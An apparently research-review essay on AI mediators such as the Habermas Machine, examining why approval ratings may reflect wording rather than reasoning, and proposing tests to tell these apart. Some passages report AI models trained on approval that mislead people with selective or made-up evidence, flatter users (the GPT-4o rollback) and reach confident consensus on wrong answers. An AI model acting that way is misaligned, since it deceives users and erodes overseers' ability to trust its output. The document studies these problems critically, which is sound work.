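Most people who used the chatbot thought it was neutral and had helped them think more carefully. Approval coincided with better discussion in this case, but nobody rated a worse chatbot for comparison.

The like-minded groups suggest how approval and quality could move in opposite directions. Their discussions scored lower overall, and their share of off-topic messages was about six percentage points higher. Their members' views also became more extreme. A mediator could probably have won high ratings from these groups by stating what everyone already believed.

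A study that collects only participants' reports can't show whether approval follows the quality of reasoning. Gelauff and colleagues (2023), for example, relied on such reports to study AI-moderated discussion. Self-reports are good evidence of whether people felt respected, but someone who heard no good counterargument may not realise that one was missing. Li and colleagues have both self-reports and measures of reasoning quality for the same 391 groups, so they could check whether groups who felt heard also argued better.

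### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A puzzle with a correct answer allows a stricter test, because researchers don't have to judge the quality of the discussion. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains discussions from 500 groups of two to five people working on the Wason card selection task, a well-studied problem in the psychology of reasoning. Each person answered alone, discussed the problem with their group in a text chat, and then answered again.

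Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, you should turn over E and 7. The E would break the rule if it had an odd number on the back, and the 7 would break it if it had a vowel. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) describes the vowel and the even number, here E and 4, as the tempting answer, but the 4 can't break the rule because any letter is allowed behind an even number.

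*What makes you change your mind?* (2022) reports that 64% of the groups did better after discussion, but the figure depends on how researchers mark the answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) studied 100 of the groups and found that 41% improved when only the exact answer counted, and 77% when partly correct answers earned some credit.

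How often the groups reached a consensus also depends on the definition:

| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded answer, including people who never posted | 100 | 24% |
| Only answers that people actually submitted | 98 | 52% |
| Only people who posted at least one message | 100 | 57% |
| Everyone, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51% |

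About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Suppose three members of a group talk and settle on E and 7, while a fourth chose E and 4 at the start and then stopped taking part. The group has no consensus under the first definition, which keeps the fourth member's original answer, but it has one under the third, which ignores that member. Both definitions are defensible, but the first treats silence as continued disagreement, which it may not be, and the third removes people who may have gone quiet because nobody persuaded them. The Habermas Machine's unanimity figures involve a similar choice, since they cover only rounds in which all five members stayed to the end.

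Under the first definition, 11 of the 100 groups agreed on the correct answer and 13 agreed on a wrong one. More than half of the 24 unanimous groups were wrong, although with so few groups the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. If a mediator had written up each group's answer, the members of those 13 groups would presumably have endorsed a wrong answer.

Agreement was still some evidence that an answer was correct, although slightly more than half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Only about 11% of the answers that members brought to these discussions were correct, compared with 46% of the answers on which groups were unanimous.

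These results don't show how often groups are wrong about the voting age. The Wason task is famous because most people make the same mistake on it, and political questions don't have an answer key. But political statements contain factual claims and inferences, and a group can unanimously accept a false claim or a bad inference.

Agreement among AI agents may be even less informative. Shao replayed the 100 discussions with agents that each started from one real participant's answer. In one version, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words so that the agents couldn't just recall the well-known solution. With the model in its reasoning mode, nearly 99% of groups reached full consensus, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. This result is a concern for platforms such as HABERMOLT, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users.

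### What the Habermas Machine leaves unchecked

The Habermas Machine has no step that would catch such a mistake. Tessler and colleagues deliberately designed it to leave aside the substance of opinions, so it never checks whether an opinion is true or an argument is sound.

If the system were given the card puzzle and all five members wrote that they would turn over E and 4, a draft recommending those cards would probably win the simulated election. The language model might include the correct answer in one of its drafts, but the reward model would predict that the members would disagree with it. If one member knew the correct answer, she could explain the error in her critique, but the others would see her argument only if the revised statement included it.

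In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues discuss ways to fill this gap. An AI system could answer participants' questions from sources the organisers had checked in advance. Participants could also challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion, modelled on the Community Notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. AI could also coach people individually before the group meets. Li and colleagues tested something similar, but their chatbot had no access to outside information and told people who asked for facts to look them up.

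Tessler and colleagues warn that such help could also unfairly silence minority views or manipulate participants. Approval ratings would be a poor test of whether the help was working. If a fact-check removed a false claim that four of the five members liked, their ratings might fall even though the statement had improved.

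## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

The Habermas Machine's designers used participants' judgements both to train the system and to evaluate it. Such training makes a system better at whatever raises people's ratings, whether that is finding a fairer compromise or wording a statement more tactfully.

### How the machine chooses among 16 drafts

The language model that writes the drafts was trained on earlier drafts that were rated highly for quality. According to the LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, a draft needed an average rating above 5 out of 7, and the researchers repeated the training three times, with new participants each time. Bakker and colleagues used a similar filter for the machine's predecessor. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted drafts that took a variety of positions.

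The reward model, which is much smaller, reads the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and produces a score for how much that member would favour the draft. It learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers split into pairs, so someone who ranked four statements supplied six comparisons. The researchers fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If drafts A and B have the scores *a* and *b* for Ruth, then:

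Chance that Ruth prefers A to B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices participants made.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave the 73% unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. So the machine would still rank the 16 drafts for Ruth even if she would reject all of them.

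The reward model was also trained to predict whether a participant had given a statement a high or low quality rating. Quality ratings therefore influenced both the writing of the drafts and the choice among them.

To choose a statement, the machine turns each member's 16 scores into a predicted ranking and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, and the group sees the winning statement. In the main experiments, Tessler and colleagues repeated this procedure to give members several statements to compare. With four statements to compare, the machine would have discarded 60 of its 64 drafts before the group saw any of them.

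The researchers collected training data from 2,473 participants and evaluation data from 2,673, and they held back 12 topics to test the machine on unfamiliar questions. These precautions guard against a system that has only learned the tastes of particular people, but not against one that has learned tastes nearly everyone shares. If most people overrate statements that sound even-handed, training will teach the system to produce such statements, and the new participants will also rate them too highly.

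### What each stage of training contributes

Researchers can find out which parts of a system matter by removing them one at a time and testing what is left, a procedure called ablation. Bakker and colleagues compared four versions of the predecessor. The first had only instructions, and the second also had three worked examples. The third had fine-tuning on statements with high quality ratings. The full version also picked the best of 16 drafts by predicted approval. This table converts their results into odds ratios for agreement, where 1 would mean that the addition made no difference:

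| Addition | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 1.05 (not significant) | 1.19 (not significant) |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality statements | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Choosing the best of 16 drafts | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Fine-tuning raised agreement more than selection did, although on new topics the difference could be due to chance. This is surprising because the researchers chose the fine-tuning statements for quality, not agreement. Participants may agree more with a well-written statement, as the fluency explanation predicts. But a high-quality statement was also supposed to justify its position, and a model trained on nearly 4,000 good examples probably makes fewer basic mistakes, such as losing track of what the members said. Some participants may also have rated statements highly for quality because they agreed with them, in which case filtering for quality would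 have partly filtered for agreement too.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe a different result for the Habermas Machine itself. They write that the simulated election (the reward model plus the combining of rankings) contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. They give no figures for this claim, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects. Both results could be right. The later reward model was trained on data from more participants, and on direct rankings instead of differences between ratings, so it may have been better at predicting what a particular member would support.

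The full system, which includes the election, doesn't always produce the statement a group prefers. In the session on compulsory voting that the LessWrong explainer describes, its statement won the first round. After the critiques, the group preferred a statement from a version with the fine-tuning but no election, though the revised statements were all very similar.

### Choosing whose approval counts

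The predecessor didn't combine rankings. Bakker and colleagues treated each member's predicted agreement as a quantity, *u*, that they could compare with other members' quantities, and combined them with a social welfare function, a rule that turns individual benefits into one score for the group:

Group score = [(*u*₁^(1 − α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1 − α)) ÷ *n*]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The number α sets how much the rule dislikes inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α approaches 1, it gives the geometric mean, which ranks drafts in the same order as multiplying the members' scores together. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied member counts, which is the Rawlsian rule. Here are two drafts with invented predictions on a scale from 1 to 7:

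| Draft | Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks A and the other two rules pick B. If Ruth is the fifth member, the choice of rule determines whether the group gets a statement she can nearly accept or one she strongly rejects.

In practice, the choice of rule made no clear difference. The researchers generated statements under all three rules and asked participants to rate them. No rule showed an advantage by its own standard. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, the utilitarian statements pleased the least satisfied member more than the Rawlsian ones did, even though the Rawlsian rule should have produced the highest minimum ratings.

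Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already favours statements that dissenters can tolerate, so all three rules tend to produce similar results. Prediction errors may also have hurt the Rawlsian rule. An average of five predictions is fairly accurate even if each one is slightly off, but the Rawlsian score depends entirely on one of them. A draft could win because the model had overestimated how much Ruth would like it.

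This null result matters for the claim that designers can make an AI mediator fairer by changing how it combines preferences, a step Tessler and colleagues call a "transparent lever". Anyone can see which rule the designers chose, but the designers would also need to show that a different rule leads to different statements.

### A toy model of selection

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval improves whatever approval depends on, but not all of it equally. Suppose a draft's predicted approval is the sum of its substance (how well its proposal suits the group) and its wording (how appealing its prose is). Suppose also that both follow a bell curve across drafts and are independent, so a draft with a good proposal is no more likely than any other to have good prose.

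The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft's total score therefore beats the average draft's by 1.77 times the standard deviation of the total. Each part contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

Gain in one part = 1.77 × (variance of that part) ÷ √(variance of the total)

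If substance and wording each have a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 2, and each part gains 1.77 ÷ √2, or 1.25. If wording has a variance of 3 and substance has a variance of 1, wording gains 2.65 and substance only 0.88. Approval rises by 3.53 in the second case, compared with 2.50 in the first, although substance improves less.

Substance can even get worse if it conflicts with wording. For example, a precise proposal may be harder to phrase in a way that everybody likes. With the same variances of 1 and 3 but a correlation of −0.7 between the two parts, wording gains 2.52 and substance loses 0.30. The group would prefer the winning draft to an average one, even though its proposal would suit them slightly less.

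The model is much simpler than the real system. It assumes that substance and wording can be separated and their effects added together, which is doubtful for something like an acknowledgement of Ruth's worry. It uses one score for the whole group, while the Habermas Machine runs an election using five predicted rankings. It also treats the 16 drafts as independent, although one language model wrote them all from the same opinions.

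The last assumption affects which case is more realistic. Drafts by one model probably resemble one another in style, so they may differ mostly in what they propose. Selection would then mainly improve substance. Fine-tuning is more likely to have changed the wording, because it affects the style of every draft at once. This is a guess, because the published results don't include the variances it depends on.

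The toy model also assumes that the reward model predicts approval perfectly. If its predictions contain errors, selection will favour drafts whose approval the reward model has overestimated. Suppose that substance and wording each have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 2. The winner's predicted approval is then 3.53 above average, but its real approval is half as far above average. Designers therefore can't use predictions to report how well a system did, and need to ask people, as the Habermas Machine's designers did.

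Errors may also be larger for some people than for others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model could be wrong more often about people from under-represented groups, or people who struggle to put their views into words. If it is wrong about Ruth, the machine will choose a draft that suits someone with different opinions. The researchers suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct any mistakes.

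### Fact-checking notes chosen for approval

A similar system writes notes for X's Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, a requirement that resembles group-aware consensus. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note appears publicly.

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, had a language model write 100 candidate notes for each post by combining notes users had already proposed. A second model, which they developed using 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how a random jury of users would rate each candidate. The predicted scores were too high at first because the model gave each simulated juror's most likely rating and chose "helpful" too often. The researchers corrected this by drawing ratings at random according to their predicted probabilities.

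Participants then compared the winning notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without being told which was which. They preferred the AI's note 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up experiment comparing the AI's note with an AI summary that hadn't gone through the scoring, participants found the note more helpful 61.5% of the time.

We can use these two figures to estimate how much of the lead came from selection. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an unscored AI summary would have beaten the best existing note about 65% of the time. The estimate is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that the AI's writing and its ability to combine several notes contributed somewhat more than choosing among 100 candidates did.

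In addition to using predicted approval, De and colleagues rejected candidates that used biased language, expressed opinions or speculation, added new links, or ran over 280 characters. These rules partly guard against the problem in the toy model, because a candidate that breaks one can't win however much the jury would like it. The character limit also keeps the AI from winning with very long notes.

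None of the rules checks whether a note is true. In the paper's main example, a post says President Biden will cancel medical debt if he is re-elected. The AI's note says he has no authority to do this alone, "as indicated by the Supreme Court's ruling on student loan forgiveness". But a ruling about student loans doesn't settle what a president can do about medical debt. The AI took the argument from a user's note and put it in calmer language, which could make people on both sides more willing to accept it.

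### Persuaded and flattered users

When questions have correct answers, researchers can test whether training for approval makes a system better or only more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model convinced people more often but wasn't correct more often, so they accepted more wrong answers. The model sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence.

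The Habermas Machine's participants also had only minutes, and they couldn't look up a claim about turnout in places that lowered the voting age. But its selection step is milder than the training in that study, because picking the best of 16 drafts can only produce something the language model might have written anyway. Training a model directly on approval can gradually teach it to write things it would never have written before.

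A system can also win approval by flattering users, without giving better answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

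Other evidence suggests that people aren't so easily won over. According to *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of high ratings for chatbot replies, while replies with personal stories or expressions of curiosity generally got lower ratings. But users who thought that AI should reflect their own values tended to rate reasoning lower than other users did, and people who wrote toxic prompts were more likely to favour toxic replies. A system that learns each person's preferences separately could therefore please some people with replies that serve them worse, such as toxic ones.

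Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, reached a similarly mixed conclusion from its own data on how people compare AI answers. Effectiveness outweighed length and flattery by about 2.5 to 1 in determining which answers people preferred, and longer answers had no general advantage. But pooling everyone's preferences into one training signal left a real reward for flattery and inflated it to more than double its true size. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that human raters have good judgement, but its warning about pooled preferences serves that interest less obviously.

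If these results carry over to group statements, most of what the Habermas Machine learned from its participants was probably worth learning. Flattery is also harder in a group. A chatbot can tell Ruth that she is right about 16-year-olds, but a group statement that did so would lose Dev's support. To help a statement win an election among five people, flattery has to please all of them. Nobody would object to a sentence such as "We have all thought carefully about this difficult question", and each member might like the statement a little more without learning anything about the voting age.

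### Approval in a group of a thousand

The Habermas Machine's designers tested it on groups of up to five, but hope a similar system could serve hundreds or thousands of people. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that simply enlarging the group and optimising for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but don't assume the same would be true in larger ones.

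Group size could matter because a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects. Suppose that 95% of people can accept a proposal to start with local elections. In a random group of five, there is a 77% chance that nobody objects (0.95⁵). In a group of 100, the chance is below 1%. A system that tries to avoid every objection could often keep the proposal in the small group but would almost always have to drop it in the large one.

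The Habermas Machine's election works by majorities, so a statement doesn't need unanimous support. If 95% of members want the statement to mention local elections, a draft that mentions them will beat one that doesn't. The danger of platitudes is greater under the Rawlsian rule. Although that rule gives Ruth the most protection in a group of five, it would let the least satisfied person in a group of 1,000 determine the score.

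Participants in the small groups seem to have favoured longer statements, so a system that had learned from those participants might produce bland statements that are long rather than short.

Tessler and colleagues also worry about faults that, unlike blandness, people can't see. A statement might include a view that no member expressed, and nobody can easily check it against 1,000 opinions. They compare this to scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of supervising a system whose work is too large or difficult for people to check unaided, and take two possible remedies from that field.

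One proposed remedy is to have AI systems criticise the statement. In earlier research, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. A critic could point out that a statement on the voting age never mentions an age, or that it attributes an opinion to "many members" when only three held it. Other AI systems could then criticise the critiques, in a kind of debate. This would help with blandness only if somebody acts on the criticism even when the blander statement has the higher approval score.

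The other remedy is to divide the task into parts small enough for people to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of 10. The machine writes a statement for each table, combines those statements in groups of 10, and then combines the 10 results into one. That makes 111 statements, and residents could read any of them to see where a view entered or dropped out. Ruth could easily check her own table's statement, because it would draw on only ten opinions.

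This plan would make mistakes easier to trace, but it might not prevent blandness, because each stage would still select for endorsement. If a specific proposal has a 70% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it has only a 34% chance of reaching the final statement. The seating would also matter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share Ruth's worry about whether 16-year-olds are ready. Seated one to a table, they would be outnumbered nine to one. If they filled ten tables of their own, the worry would probably be the main point of ten statements. Tessler and colleagues present the three-stage plan as a subject for research, and even its first stage would use groups twice as large as any they have tested.

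## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict high approval, so a high average can't decide between them. Researchers have to change something that should matter on one explanation but not on another, and see whether approval moves. Here are rough predictions for six tests:

| Test | If members approve of the reasoning | If they merely accept the statement | If they like the wording |
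|---|---|---|---|
| Put a human mediator's draft into the machine's prose | Little change | Little change | Approval rises |
| Show a statement the machine wrote for another group | Approval falls somewhat | Approval falls | Little change |
| Damage the reasons but keep the conclusion | Approval falls | Little change | Little change |
| Ask about the proposal again after a month, or after balanced information | Little change | Approval falls | Approval falls |
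| Ask members to sign, vote or pay | Most do | Many don't | Many don't |
| Ask affected people who took no part | They approve too | They approve less | They approve too |

No single test separates all three explanations, so researchers would need to combine several tests. Each test also has a weakness that could produce the result an explanation predicts even if that explanation is wrong.

### Changing the wording or the group

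In the rewording test, a language model would rewrite Colin's draft in the machine's style, keeping the length and the proposal the same. Groups would then choose between the two versions without knowing where either came from. The test could use prompts from *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of AI-polished writing. These prompts specify how much to polish a text, in some cases by setting the exact number of words to edit, and require the model to keep the meaning the same. If approval rose steadily with the amount of polishing, that would be better evidence for the wording explanation than a single comparison.

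Telling a model to keep the meaning doesn't ensure that it will. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, notes or finished paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Writers preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and guessed what the writers were like. With AI, writers seemed clearer and more confident, but also more extreme in their politics. Even when the model only rewrote a finished paragraph, readers' ratings moved by an average of 4.8 points on 100-point scales.

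A perfectly neutral rewrite may be impossible, because readers tend to see clear writing as a sign of firmer opinions. Röttger and colleagues trained models to pick the AI draft that least distorted the writer's stance. Choosing drafts this way cut the shift towards extremity by more than half, but also reduced the gains in clarity and confidence. The share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

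Asking Colin to approve the rewrite wouldn't be much of a safeguard. The writers in the main study edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, although most disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme. It would be better to have outside raters list what each version recommends and concedes, and to drop the pairs whose lists differ.

Researchers would also need to limit how much the AI writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI kept its lead over elite debaters even after they were coached, and lost it only when the researchers held its output to human levels. This test isolates the amount of output, but it doesn't separate content from wording, because a longer message can contain more arguments as well as more prose.

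A test that avoids rewriting would show Ruth's group its own statement and one that the machine wrote for other people. Both would answer the same question in the same style, but only one would draw on the group's opinions. If members liked them equally, their approval would have little to do with what they had told the machine. Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the model never saw some members' opinions, and the results suggest that members would prefer the statement written for them.

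This test works poorly if the two groups have similar opinions. If both split four to one in favour of votes at 16, their statements might be nearly interchangeable, and members could like both for their content. Researchers should therefore pair groups that started with different majorities. Even then, members could prefer their own group's statement for its reasons or because they find it acceptable, so the test is useful mainly for testing the wording explanation.

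### Damaging the reasons

The reason given in the invented statement for lowering the voting age is that young taxpayers deserve a say. Researchers could replace that reason with the claim that towns have held local elections for well over a century. This sentence is smooth and harmless, but it gives no reason to let 16-year-olds vote. If the group's ratings stayed the same, the original reason probably did little to win approval.

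Researchers would have to choose carefully which sentence to damage. If they removed the sentence about whether 16-year-olds are ready and Ruth's rating fell, this might be because the text had lost an argument or because it no longer acknowledged her doubt. Deleting reasons also shortens the text, so it would be better to replace them with text of similar length. Coders could use the Discourse Quality Index to confirm that the damaged version is less well justified.

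Unchanged approval would also be ambiguous. Amina already believed that local elections were the right place to start, so she might endorse the recommendation for her own reasons, even if the statement defended it badly. But her quality rating should fall if she notices the gap in the argument. It would be much more worrying if a group's endorsement and quality ratings both stayed level, because that would suggest that members either didn't notice the bad argument or didn't care.

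### Asking again, at a cost, or outside the group

A month later, researchers could ask the members about the proposal in plain words, without showing them the machine's paragraph, so that its prose would not be there to influence those who had mainly liked the writing. Amina should still favour starting with local elections, while Tom, who only accepted the statement, should go back to wanting a voting age of 17 for every election.

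People also change their minds for other reasons over a month, and the least interested may not reply. A comparison group of similar people who never saw the statement would show how much opinions change without it.

Balanced information is a harder test than time alone. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a report on deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, describes a suitable model. Participants got briefing materials, reviewed by an expert advisory group, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discussed the proposals in groups of 8 to 10 and put questions to experts. The whole process took about 10 hours. A control group answered the same final survey. Ruth's group could get similar materials about places that have lowered the voting age.

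However, a fall in approval after a briefing wouldn't prove that the earlier approval was shallow, because the group may have reasoned well from what it knew and then learned something important. Researchers could ask members who changed their minds which fact or argument persuaded them.

Researchers could also ask members to act on their ratings. Members might sign a petition in their own names, vote on the proposal in a secret ballot, or donate part of their fee to a campaign for it. The action should be separate from the group's business, because a member might sign a letter on the group's behalf but refuse to sign it as a private citizen. Some people who fully agree with the proposal will also refuse, because they value their privacy or need the money. Asking members to sign something they wrote themselves would give a baseline for how often people refuse for reasons other than disagreement.

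Wording still affects approval when expressing it costs money. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers decided how much of 20p of real money to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. On average, they gave 1.56p more when AI had helped with the paragraph. The increase was 2.49p where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and 0.58p where it had changed this least.

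In the last test in the table, people who took no part rate the statement. Adults who resemble the members, but never wrote an opinion or criticised a draft, have no reason to approve out of loyalty to the process. If they rated the statement much lower than members with the same starting positions did, having a say could explain some of the members' approval. Members might also have changed their minds during the session, which could produce the same gap, so the researchers would also need the members' later positions.

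Sixteen-year-olds should rate the statement too, because the decision is about them. This would test a separate question, whether the statement is acceptable to the people it affects. Their interests differ from the members', and they can be just as susceptible to good prose, so a high rating from them wouldn't rule out the wording explanation.

### Splitting the AI's lead into wording and content

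The rewording test can also estimate how much of the AI's lead over human mediators comes from its prose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reworded human drafts beat the originals in 55% of comparisons, and that the AI's statements beat the reworded drafts in 51%.

Percentages like these don't add up directly, but odds multiply, and so their logarithms add:

| Comparison | Win rate | Odds | Log-odds |
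|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded human draft against the original | 55% | 1.22 | 0.201 |
| AI statement against the reworded draft | 51% | 1.04 | 0.040 |
| AI statement against the original (implied) | 56% | 1.27 | 0.241 |

The implied lead is the same 56% that Tessler and colleagues found. Wording accounts for about 83% of it (0.201 ÷ 0.241), and the AI's choice of content accounts for the rest.

This calculation assumes that the effects of wording and content add on the log-odds scale, but they may not, because good prose might help a good compromise more than a bad one. Researchers could check by comparing the AI's statements directly with the original drafts. If the AI won 60% of the time instead of 56%, the assumption would be wrong. They could also add a fourth text, the AI's proposal in an amateur's prose, to see whether wording matters equally for both proposals.

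The more serious problem is the number of comparisons. For a win rate near 50%, a study needs roughly this many to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

Comparisons needed = (1.4 ÷ difference from 50%)²

About 800 comparisons would be enough to tell 55% from 50%, since (1.4 ÷ 0.05)² is 784. Telling 51% from 50% would take (1.4 ÷ 0.01)², or nearly 20,000. If each person judged three questions, that would require more than 6,500 people.

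Those figures also assume that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't when five people judge the same two texts. If the correlation between their choices were 0.2, each required number would be 1.8 times as large (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 1,400 comparisons for the wording effect and 35,000 for the content effect.

The 83% would be very uncertain in any study of realistic size. With 800 independent comparisons for each of the two win rates, the results would be compatible with wording explaining anywhere from less than half of the lead to more than all of it. If it explained more than all of it, the AI's proposals would be slightly worse than the humans'. A study that size could still be useful, because a result of 51% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which would make a content advantage as large as 55% unlikely.

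### Measures that researchers have proposed

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, published in May 2026, sets out the most complete plan for measuring more than approval. The plan would compare trained human moderators, an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine, and a system that also lets participants trace and challenge the wording of a statement. It would also test two versions of that last system, one without tracing and one without challenges, to find out what each feature contributes.

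Participants would rate and compare the statements and answer established questions about fair procedure. Outside evaluators would judge clarity, informativeness and fairness. Researchers would also track whether minority views survive from round to round, how far positions move, how often people challenge the text and whether the challenges succeed. The plan recommends human raters over language models for judging fairness. Where possible, participants wouldn't know who had mediated, and researchers would check afterwards whether they had guessed.

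Nobody appears to have run this study, and it might be too small. The plan's recommended 150 people per condition would be plenty to detect the assumed difference in endorsement of half a standard deviation, but the AI's lead in 2024 was only about 0.17 standard deviations. A study with 150 people per condition would detect a difference that small only about 31% of the time, even if nobody's ratings depended on their group. Raising this to 80% would require about 540 people per condition.

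The plan also has no condition that changes only the prose. If the AI beat the human moderators, researchers would know more about what else had improved, but not how much of the approval was due to wording. Adding a condition with reworded human statements would fix this fairly cheaply, since it would require no extra moderators.

The system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* is a questionnaire about a whole decision process, not an experiment. It asks about the quality of the process, whether the authority in charge will act on the result, and whether the public trusts it. The published card for the Habermas Machine covers only the quality of the process. According to that card, the group statements are clear but not directly actionable, nobody has fully tested the machine's robustness, and someone who submits a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others.

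Michiel Bakker helped build the Habermas Machine and co-wrote the paper, so the card isn't an independent assessment, though it is fairly candid. It is a good way to find problems that don't show up in a rating, such as people missing from the group. The unanswered questions include whether the public and important stakeholders accept the decision as legitimate, which is the reason to ask people who took no part.

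Two studies of AI mediators in disputes show why measures like these are useful. In the first study in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, participants' own reports were broadly similar whether an AI or a human had prepared them. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the humans'. People who had talked to the AI later rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. The study was small, but its self-reports alone would not have revealed that the AI might be making people less flexible. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* measured the emotion in the messages and found that negative emotion fell after the AI mediator spoke but not after a human one did.

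### Asking the public about aims and experts about means

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) try to make approval more meaningful by asking the public about aims and leaving the means to experts. They argue that when people judge a rule, they mix up what they want with what they predict the rule will do. For example, someone might reject a good rule for a chatbot because she wrongly expects it to backfire.

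They tried this on chatbot conversations about mental health, with about 600 participants representative of the US public and seven mental health experts. GPT-4 drafted aims from statements that different parts of the public had agreed with, and the experts refined them. A new sample then voted on the aims. Each aim needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic and political segment.

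The final sets of aims had 96% to 98% support overall, and 92% to 96% in the least favourable segment. An earlier process had produced a policy on the same subject with 76% support, and Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions made the difference. This is plausible, but aims are also easier to agree on when they leave the difficult choices for later. Almost everyone wants a user in crisis to survive, but they can still disagree about whether a chatbot should contact somebody on the user's behalf.

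Experts made those choices by writing 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation. They also rated the rules, and each rule's score was the share of experts who thought it would advance an aim minus the share who thought it would set the aim back, averaged over all the aims. The average score was 0.35, which could mean, for example, that 45% expected a rule to help and 10% expected it to do harm. A language model then used the rules to score 65 chatbot responses, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well the responses served the aims.

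The public's 96% applies only to the aims. Participants didn't vote on the rules or rate the 65 responses, so they might have objected to some of them. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that support is an imperfect measure of what the public wants. They suggest having people deliberate about an aim for longer and then measuring how much time they would give to achieving it, which is similar to asking how much they would pay for it.

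The same division could make ratings of a group statement easier to interpret. Ruth could rate the aim of giving young people practice in public decisions separately from the claim that voting in local elections would provide that practice. She would probably endorse the aim and doubt the claim, because she prefers school councils. Experts could tell the group what happened in places that lowered the voting age, but they couldn't decide for Ruth how much risk is worth taking.

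### What to report beside the average

Researchers can improve their results tables without running any new experiment. This one describes an invented study of 100 groups of five:

| | AI's statements | Human mediators' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | "Do you personally agree with this statement?" (1 to 7) | The same |
| People who answered | 480 of 500 | 480 of 500 |
| Average rating | 5.3 | 5.1 |
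| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average of each group's lowest rating | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Groups in which somebody disagreed | 52% | 38% |
| Objections left unanswered, per group | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The AI's statements had higher average approval, but more groups had at least one member who disagreed with the AI's statement. Whether the higher average is worth the added disagreement depends on what the statement is for. A group choosing a slogan can ignore one unhappy member more easily than a group whose members must abide by the decision.

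Some of this is already normal practice. Bakker and colleagues reported results for each group's lowest rating as well as its average, and published the full distribution of ratings. Konya and colleagues reported support in the least favourable segment. Studies report objections less often, although the Habermas Machine collects written critiques in every full session. A rater could count how many of those critiques the final statement addresses.

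The table should include the exact question asked, because readers will otherwise guess at the wording. It should also include baseline results. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, 50 experts voted on statements about RNA-based medicines before either people or an AI-assisted process revised them. In that vote, 71.4% of the statements in the human arm reached consensus, compared with 46.4% in the AI arm. If the paper had reported only the final votes, readers could have credited human revision with consensus that already existed.
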